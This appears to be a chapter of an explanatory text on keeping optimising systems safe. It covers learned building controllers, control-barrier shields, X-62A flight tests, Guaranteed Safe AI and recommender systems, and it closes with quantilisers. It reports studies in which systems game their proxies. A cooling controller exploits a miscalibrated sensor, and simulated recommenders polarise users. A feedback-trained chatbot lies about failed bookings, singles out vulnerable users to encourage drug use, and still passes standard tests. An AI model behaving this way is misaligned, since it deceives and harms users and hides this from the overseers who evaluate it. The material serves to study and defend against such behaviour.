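
The controller considered up to 100,000 permitted actions at each step, which allows up to about 17 bits of selection. A search that large, like the bridge program's, tends to pick options that its evaluator overrates. The controller therefore added σ to the energy prediction as well. An action with a predicted power use of 500 kW and a σ of 60 kW would lose to one with 520 kW and a σ of 10 kW, because 560 kW is more than 530 kW. On about 5% of steps, the controller instead favoured uncertain actions that had passed the constraint check, to learn from them.

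Each trial lasted three months. The new controller and the building's conventional one ran the plant on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. The savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 comparison with past performance, especially because Trane's engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand. But it covers only two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

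#### What went wrong

At first, the ten networks ignored the actions they were supposed to evaluate. Their training data came from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and often made the same choices, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone. Those predictions were useless for choosing between actions. Checking whether the networks agreed would not have exposed the problem, since all ten could ignore the actions in the same way.

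Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks on relationships that cooling engineers already knew, such as that running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. They then cut the number of inputs and trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

The constraints were also hard to specify. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The new controller satisfied the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional one, which is acceptable for keeping shoppers cool but does not guarantee that the constraints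 will always be met.

One constraint stopped chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Without it, an optimiser that considered only energy use might have worn them out. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to plan around this limit, so the team wrote a fixed rule for the number of chillers.

Sensors drifted, jumped or got stuck on one value. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. The team counted this as an improvement, because the controller had corrected for a miscalibrated sensor. But if the main sensor had been wrong instead, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

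The conventional controller took over automatically when the AI found no permitted action, or when the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Staff at Trane or on the AI team could also switch the AI off if its recommendations worried them, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

### How a shield works

The filter in those buildings relied on predictions that neural networks had learned from limited data. Control engineers can get a stronger assurance from a shield, a separate mechanism that replaces a controller's action when that action would take the system out of a set of safe states. They start with a function h(x) of the system's state x that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a server room that must not exceed 27°C, h can be 27 minus the temperature in °C.

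A shield could simply block any action that would make h negative, but the room could then warm right up to the limit in a single step. A common rule slows the approach:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × h(current state),

where a is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. An h that a controller can always keep within such a rule is called a control barrier function.

If the room is at 24°C, h is 3. With a = 0.2, the next h must be at least 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the room may warm by at most 0.6°C, to 24.6°C. The permitted rise then shrinks at every step:

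| Steps | Lowest permitted h | Highest permitted temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 24.00°C |
| 1 | 2.40 | 24.60°C |
| 2 | 1.92 | 25.08°C |
| 5 | 0.98 | 26.02°C |
| 10 | 0.32 | 26.68°C |

The room can keep approaching 27°C but never reaches it. A larger value of a permits a faster approach. The rule also requires cooling when the room is already too hot. At 28°C, h is −1, so the next h must be at least −0.8, which means the room has to cool to 27.8°C or below.

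These safety layers work only if the controller always has an action that satisfies the rule. Suppose the limit is 27°C, full cooling takes two steps to have any effect, and the room warms by 0.3°C in each of them. A room at 26.5°C is still within the limit, but it will reach 27.1°C whatever the controller does. To prevent a violation, full cooling has to start at 26.4°C or below.

#### Switching to a backup

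Engineers can use a backup controller, a simple routine such as running every chiller at full power, to determine when a safety shield must override the learned controller. The shield repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over immediately. The learned controller stays in charge as long as the simulated backup keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

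Automatic ground collision avoidance on military jets uses the same idea. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if that path leads to a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and that hard manoeuvres can make a pilot pass out.

A sudden switch can be disruptive, so some shields look for the safe action closest to the one the controller wanted. Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands instead:

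command = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × backup's command.

While the aircraft is safe, the backup's share of the command is λ = e^(−βh), where h is the margin that would remain if the backup took over now. A larger β makes the backup intervene later. With β = 1, the backup supplies about 5% of the command at h = 3, 61% at h = 0.5, and all of it at h = 0.

The safety argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. As with proof checking, people can leave the search untrusted and concentrate on a smaller component, in this case the shield. But a shield relies on sensors and a model of the physical system, either of which can be wrong.

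### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the military research agency DARPA. Learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

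The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated runs and had beaten human pilots in simulation. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), those simulations had no rules to stop an agent from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. An agent could therefore learn to win with a turn that would damage a real aircraft. The programme added rules against this shortly before the live flights.

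The aircraft also had an older safety layer, which engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged when they upgraded its computers for AI. According to The Air Current, this layer monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found these trips disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. But he trusted them enough to rate every test flight as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

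There were also rules for breaking off a fight. Shield AI, a company whose agents flew the aircraft, gives the example of a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet on its page *Autonomy for the World*.

The two pilots on board could switch between agents or disengage the AI. Officials told Defense News that the pilots never had to take over the flying, and Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

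None of these accounts gives the number of safety trips. The pilots' record doesn't show it either, because a trip disconnects the software automatically. Officials also declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilot. The published record therefore doesn't show how good the agents were in real flight or how much the safety layer had to restrain them.

The flights continued in April 2026, when AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. A second set of tests that month included new safety rules to keep autonomous systems within limits set by their operators. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the purpose of these rules but gives no figures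 for how often they intervened.

#### A pilot tries to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues published much more detail about their own shield, Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the AI agent and deliberately tried to fly past the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the shield had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. Other tests added a boundary on the ground that the aircraft must not cross, or a 4 g limit on how hard it could turn or pull up.

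Across 14 tests in five flights, the shield enforced the altitude limits and the boundary, but the g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had kept the commands within the limit, but the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. The model treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind, and the mathematical guarantee applies only as far as the model is accurate.

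When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

A pilot trying to break the limits tests the shield better than ordinary flying does. But 14 tests are very few, and people had played against KataGo for years before a trained adversary found its weakness. The flights also didn't test the shield with a learned agent in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related shield around a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

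Engineers generally don't rely on a shield alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. A shield guards against collisions and boundary violations, the older safety trips provide a second automatic layer, and a human pilot watches, ready to take control.

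### Guaranteed Safe AI

A shield for a server room needs a model of the server room. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much broader version of the method, which they called Guaranteed Safe AI. Mateusz quotes their summary of its three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. For the server room, this would be the equations that predict temperature.
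- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a temperature of 27°C or less.
- A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The most ambitious variant is Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. Advanced AI systems would help people build a detailed simulation of the world, and other AI systems would propose courses of action. People would carry out a proposal only if it met their requirements in the simulation. Mateusz points out that the AI systems helping to build the simulation might introduce flaws, deliberately or through lack of skill. To address this, Dalrymple proposes having them write the simulation in a human-designed language that software can check formally.

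In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes how the UK programme she directs would build these parts. A specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The proof could rest on a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence shows that the system is safe. The function h in the server-room example is a simple certificate, but for a complicated system the certificate could itself be a neural network. As with formal proofs, checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

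#### The objection about open domains

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model outside a few well-understood domains. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. A sound model allows for everything that could really happen. A model that allows anything at all is sound, but it can't support a useful proof. A useful model has to rule things out, and nobody knows what can safely be ruled out for human behaviour.

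The commenter adds that advocates of using AI only where sound models exist should estimate how much economically valuable work that would cover.

In another comment on the same post, a critic calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible" and sees a contradiction in planning to monitor a system that supposedly has a guarantee. The second objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. It therefore makes sense to check the model against new observations, and Ammann plans monitoring for this purpose.

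Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK programme, replies that critics overstate what the approach promises. It doesn't require a guaranteed failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Verifiers can also provide something weaker than a full formal proof.

This answers part of the objection. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the server room will exceed 27°C in the next step. The room is at 26°C, and somebody might leave a door open, which would add 2°C. Engineers don't know the exact chance of this, but they are confident it is between 0.1% and 0.5% per step. If nothing else could heat the room that much, even a 0.5% chance satisfies the specification. Ammann wants world models to handle this kind of uncertainty, where only the range of a probability is known.

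But if nobody thinks of the door, the model gives a probability of zero and the proof is worthless. Layzell's circuits depended on a soldering iron for the same reason, and an open domain contains far more that modellers could overlook. A stronger optimiser is also more likely to find plans that pass only because the model is wrong. In one of Mateusz's examples, an AI surgeon tries out its movements on a digital model of the patient. Mateusz wants the surgeon to be unable to understand the simulation well enough to break it.

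Domains that include people are especially hard to model because people react to what the system does. Ammann's list of possible applications includes some of these domains, such as hospital triage and robots that work around humans.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the main public test of these ideas. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would produce controllers with mathematical safety guarantees for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. It hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

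Two large parts of that plan are gone. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money towards mathematical tools that such models could use.

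ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to see whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A DARPA programme provides a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs used to take too much human work to apply widely.

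ARIA's change of direction takes the programme towards software, where the rules are much better defined than in a hospital or a power grid, so success there wouldn't answer the objection about open domains. The change wasn't made because world models had failed, and the first-round projects on physical systems will run to completion. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

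Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to physical systems once the tools mature. Each system would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which together would carry a safety certificate. She has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

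## Recommender systems: optimisers with open-ended objectives

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. Platforms usually score it by engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent, so its model has to include people's behaviour, whereas a model of a server room can leave people out apart from the doors they open. No human editor could pick from thousands of posts for each of a billion users, so the system is far better than any person at this one task. Its objective is open-ended because a feed could always get more clicks.

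### How a feed ranker works

On a social media platform, the recommender is often a program that ranks posts for each user's feed:

1. It collects candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the user follows.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways.
3. It combines these predictions into one score per post.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.
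5. It records what the user does, which becomes training data for later predictions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose a ranker gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. The ranker puts B first, even if most of the replies are angry.

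The ranker can only choose the next item, but this doesn't limit its effects. Unlike a move in Go, a post can change a reader's mood, opinions or habits, which affect how the reader responds to later posts.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user clicks 0.5 times a round if the system leaves their tastes alone. The system could instead push one kind of content that the user doesn't much like at first. The user would click only 0.3 times a round for five rounds, but would then acquire a taste for it and click 0.8 times in every later round.

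Leaving the user alone brings 0.5H clicks over H rounds. Pushing brings 0.3 clicks in each of the first five rounds and 0.8 in each of the other H − 5, for a total of 5 × 0.3 + 0.8(H − 5) = 0.8H − 2.5.

| Rounds (H) | Clicks if left alone | Clicks if pushed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 77.5 |

Changing the user leads to more clicks only from the ninth round on. A system that maximises only the next few clicks would therefore never do it, but one that maximises total clicks over 100 rounds would, even without being instructed to influence anyone, much as a chess engine gives up a piece to win later. This is one argument for shortening an optimiser's horizon.

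This differs from the exploits that evolutionary searches found. GenProg's empty lists passed because the tests were faulty, but here the click counter is accurate and the user really does click more. The numbers also don't show whether the user is worse off, because they would fit both someone a feed had drawn into conspiracy theories and someone a music service had taught to enjoy jazz.

### The incentive in simulations

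In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, but also by making its users more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away.

They separate the question of whether an incentive exists from whether training reveals it to the learner. A program trained only on immediate reward normally behaves as if long-term incentives weren't there. To test how reliable this is, they had a program choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting, with a reward that also depended on its own previous choice:

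| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect every time, and simple learning algorithms almost always learned to do so.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still trained on immediate reward, but those that had already been cooperating tended to have higher scores at the point of replacement. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, settled on cooperating 80–90%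 of the time in three of five runs.

Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where seeing a topic always made users more interested in it. The recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

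Besides training rankers, platforms test them on groups of users and keep the ones that bring people back. In principle, this selection could favour a ranker that changes its users, even if training optimised only for the next click.

#### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a precise definition of manipulation as a learned strategy. They compare the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real recommender is exploiting "user tampering".

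In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click articles from their own side later, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

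The recommender used Q-learning and had no direct access to these probabilities. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. During the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them would have made them click more.

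A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks as the manipulative one. It picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. A platform in this position would therefore lose little by forbidding manipulation. But repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy, even though its advantage was small.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, drawing loosely on experiments in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not whether real users have one strong enough to be worth using.

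#### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before a platform deploys it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate the same users with a new recommender.

A platform also needs to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points: the preferences a user started with, and the ones the user would have developed with a feed of random items. Their training score adds up three quantities with equal weight:

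score = value to the user now + value to the user as they started + value to the user after a random feed.

All three quantities refer to the items the user picked. A recommender that transforms people's tastes can do well on the first but badly on the other two.

| Recommender | Value to user now | Value to user as they started | Value to user after a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
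| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on long-term engagement, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would originally have considered worthless. Adding the two terms fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the short-term system's level. A company that depends on advertising would be reluctant to accept that loss.

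These results also come from simulated users, whose behaviour became more predictable when they held certain preferences, so the long-term recommender could benefit from pushing them towards those preferences. The method applies the general idea of penalising an optimiser's side effects to its effects on users, and it discourages welcome changes as well as harmful ones. A random feed is also a questionable standard of what is natural, because people without a recommender would search for things and listen to their friends.

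### Evidence from real platforms

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had selected for each user, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the ranker's influence from users' choices about whom to follow.

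The differences below are in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about the most recent tweets:

| Measure | Ranker's tweets compared with most recent tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 SD |
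| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranker was therefore raising engagement while choosing political tweets that people said they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets in each person's feed by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want gives a better proxy in some respects, but it could also leave them hearing mostly from people they agree with.

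All of this can happen without any plan to change people. If angry tweets get more replies today, a ranker that optimises only for today's replies will select them. The audit also recorded each feed at a single moment, so it couldn't measure how readers changed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether the order of a feed can change its readers. It involved 1,256 consenting participants on X (formerly Twitter). For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and software re-ranked participants' feeds to show more or fewer of them. The re-ranking changed how much participants disliked the other party, which is known as affective polarisation. Seeing more of these posts also made participants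 sadder and angrier straight away.

The simulations assume that ranking can change people, and this experiment supports that assumption with real users. But the researchers chose what to promote, whereas a manipulative recommender would have to learn what to promote through training. The changed users would also have to click more later, as they do in the toy model, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

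Evidence about lasting effects is mixed. Guess and colleagues (2023), cited by Milli and colleagues, found in an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on affective polarisation over periods of up to three months. Experiments like this can miss slower changes in what people post. If angry posts reach more readers, people may learn to write more of them, and then even an unranked feed becomes angrier. Researchers have also become more doubtful that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extremist videos, because later studies found that viewers often reach these videos through subscriptions and links from other sites.

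The evidence that any deployed recommender has *learned* to manipulate people is weak. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence happens in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would be hard to apply because it requires a comparison with users whose preferences recommendations can't change. An investigator could instead look for the pattern from their simulation, a run of unpopular recommendations followed by more clicks than before. But only the platforms have the data for this, and a recommender that was only testing new topics might produce a similar pattern.

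The possibility still deserves attention because the incentive also exists outside simulations. Carroll and colleagues note that companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning (the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning), with significant gains in performance.

### Removing the credit for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an agent's incentive to change people instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to harm on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs.

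A recommendation can lead to clicks by two routes:

- recommendation → click
- recommendation → change in the user's preferences → later clicks

A path-specific objective gives a recommender credit for satisfying the user's preferences, but not for changing them. To calculate it, designers choose a default, such as recommending at random, and estimate how the user's preferences would have developed under that default. They then score every plan against those estimated preferences, even if the plan would change the user's actual preferences.

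In the toy model, suppose that the default leaves the user's tastes unchanged. Pushing still brings 0.3 clicks a round for the first five rounds. From then on, the score assumes a user who never acquired the new taste and who clicks at most 0.5 times a round. The most that pushing can score is

1.5 + 0.5(H − 5) = 0.5H − 1,

which is one click less than leaving the user alone. This is true however large H is, so a longer horizon no longer makes pushing worthwhile.

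A path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises the system for changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 for reaching it by a long path, by which time it has melted. A person stands on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score would treat the person as still in the way after a push. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path.

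Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests. Accurate recommendations change them more because they repeat the same topics.

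The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed when nothing is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but they acknowledge that it is hard to prove. If the posts a person finds most interesting today are also the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender could radicalise that person while getting credit only for today's clicks.

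#### Where to draw the line

Designers have to decide which parts of a user are delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. In real data, someone who opens an app every night because it is useful may look just as loyal as someone who can't stop opening it. If musical taste counts as delicate, the music service gets no credit for the pleasure its user now takes in jazz.

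The default is also difficult to choose. The simplest option is to freeze a model of the user's current preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If a user became interested in politics independently of the system, it would keep recommending very little political content.

Even with the line drawn, designers can't measure the quantity they need. Farquhar and colleagues explain that no experiment can identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Such an experiment would have to measure how people respond to one long series of recommendations while their preferences develop as if they had seen another. Designers therefore need to simulate how people change, and the same objection applies that critics raised against Guaranteed Safe AI, that nobody has an adequate model of human psychology.

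### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions has an objective much like a feed ranker's, with many more ways to raise it, because it can write anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The chatbot learned different tactics in different settings:

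| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Talking about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage the user |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
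| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These conversations were only one or two exchanges long. A short horizon gave no protection here, because influencing the user paid off almost immediately.

The team then made the conversations about harmful urges more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, such as signs that they were easily persuaded. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

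Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder to spot.

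Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but a later experiment at Meta used real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a larger Llama model partly on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a reply. People gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the team trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

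| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said it turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. A system rewarded for time spent would have had the opposite incentive, to keep the conversation going, so a small difference in the proxy can change how a system treats people.

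Needless goodbyes are a much milder problem than encouraging drug use. The rewards for helpfulness and safety may have prevented worse behaviour, and Han and colleagues found that reducing the weight on hearts limited the goodbyes. But hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially open to influence. If a chatbot treated one user in fifty differently, that would also be hard to detect from average scores for helpfulness and safety.

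### Oversight under the Digital Services Act

Researchers outside a platform usually see only the data that browser extensions or volunteers can provide. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators more power. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and take measures to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

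The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, announced three relevant findings in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission found in February that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" and promised to challenge the finding. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in turnover in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

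In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The features at issue are infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (*EU*, 2026), Meta must disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

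Removing these two features would restrict how a platform delivers content without changing the ranker's objective. A feed that pauses after every 20 posts gives users a moment to stop and the ranker fewer chances to influence them, but the ranker would still choose those 20 posts to maximise engagement.

The third finding, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind TikTok shows them. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. A recommender could produce this effect just by predicting the next response well. A path-specific objective might not prevent it, because each video would still earn credit for the attention it directly received.

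Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that a platform failed to assess or reduce a risk. It doesn't have to prove that an algorithm learned to manipulate anyone, so it can avoid the hardest question about recommenders. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". All three findings were preliminary, so the companies can respond before any final decision.

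Auditors face the problem that Williams and colleagues found with standard tests. A recommender might look harmless on average and still do serious damage to a small group. The November finding focuses particularly on minors and vulnerable adults, so an audit of TikTok's remedies would have to examine what those users see, not just what a typical user sees.

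## Quantilisers: limiting how hard a system optimises

A feed ranker shows the highest-scoring posts first, and Google's cooling controller picks the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use. Both take the top option, where errors in a score do the most damage. A quantiliser instead picks at random from the better options. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers in 2015 for powerful AI systems whose objective leaves out things people care about.

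### How a quantiliser chooses

The designers of a quantiliser choose a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution of actions they regard as acceptably safe, such as what people usually do in the same situation. The quantiliser ranks the actions by a proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution comes from human traders, who have four kinds of plan, and q is 0.1:

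| Plan | Expected profit | Base distribution | 0.1-quantiliser | Maximiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause a crash and profit from it | £1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Research individual companies | £2,000 | 7.99% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | £500 | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| Hold cash | £0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

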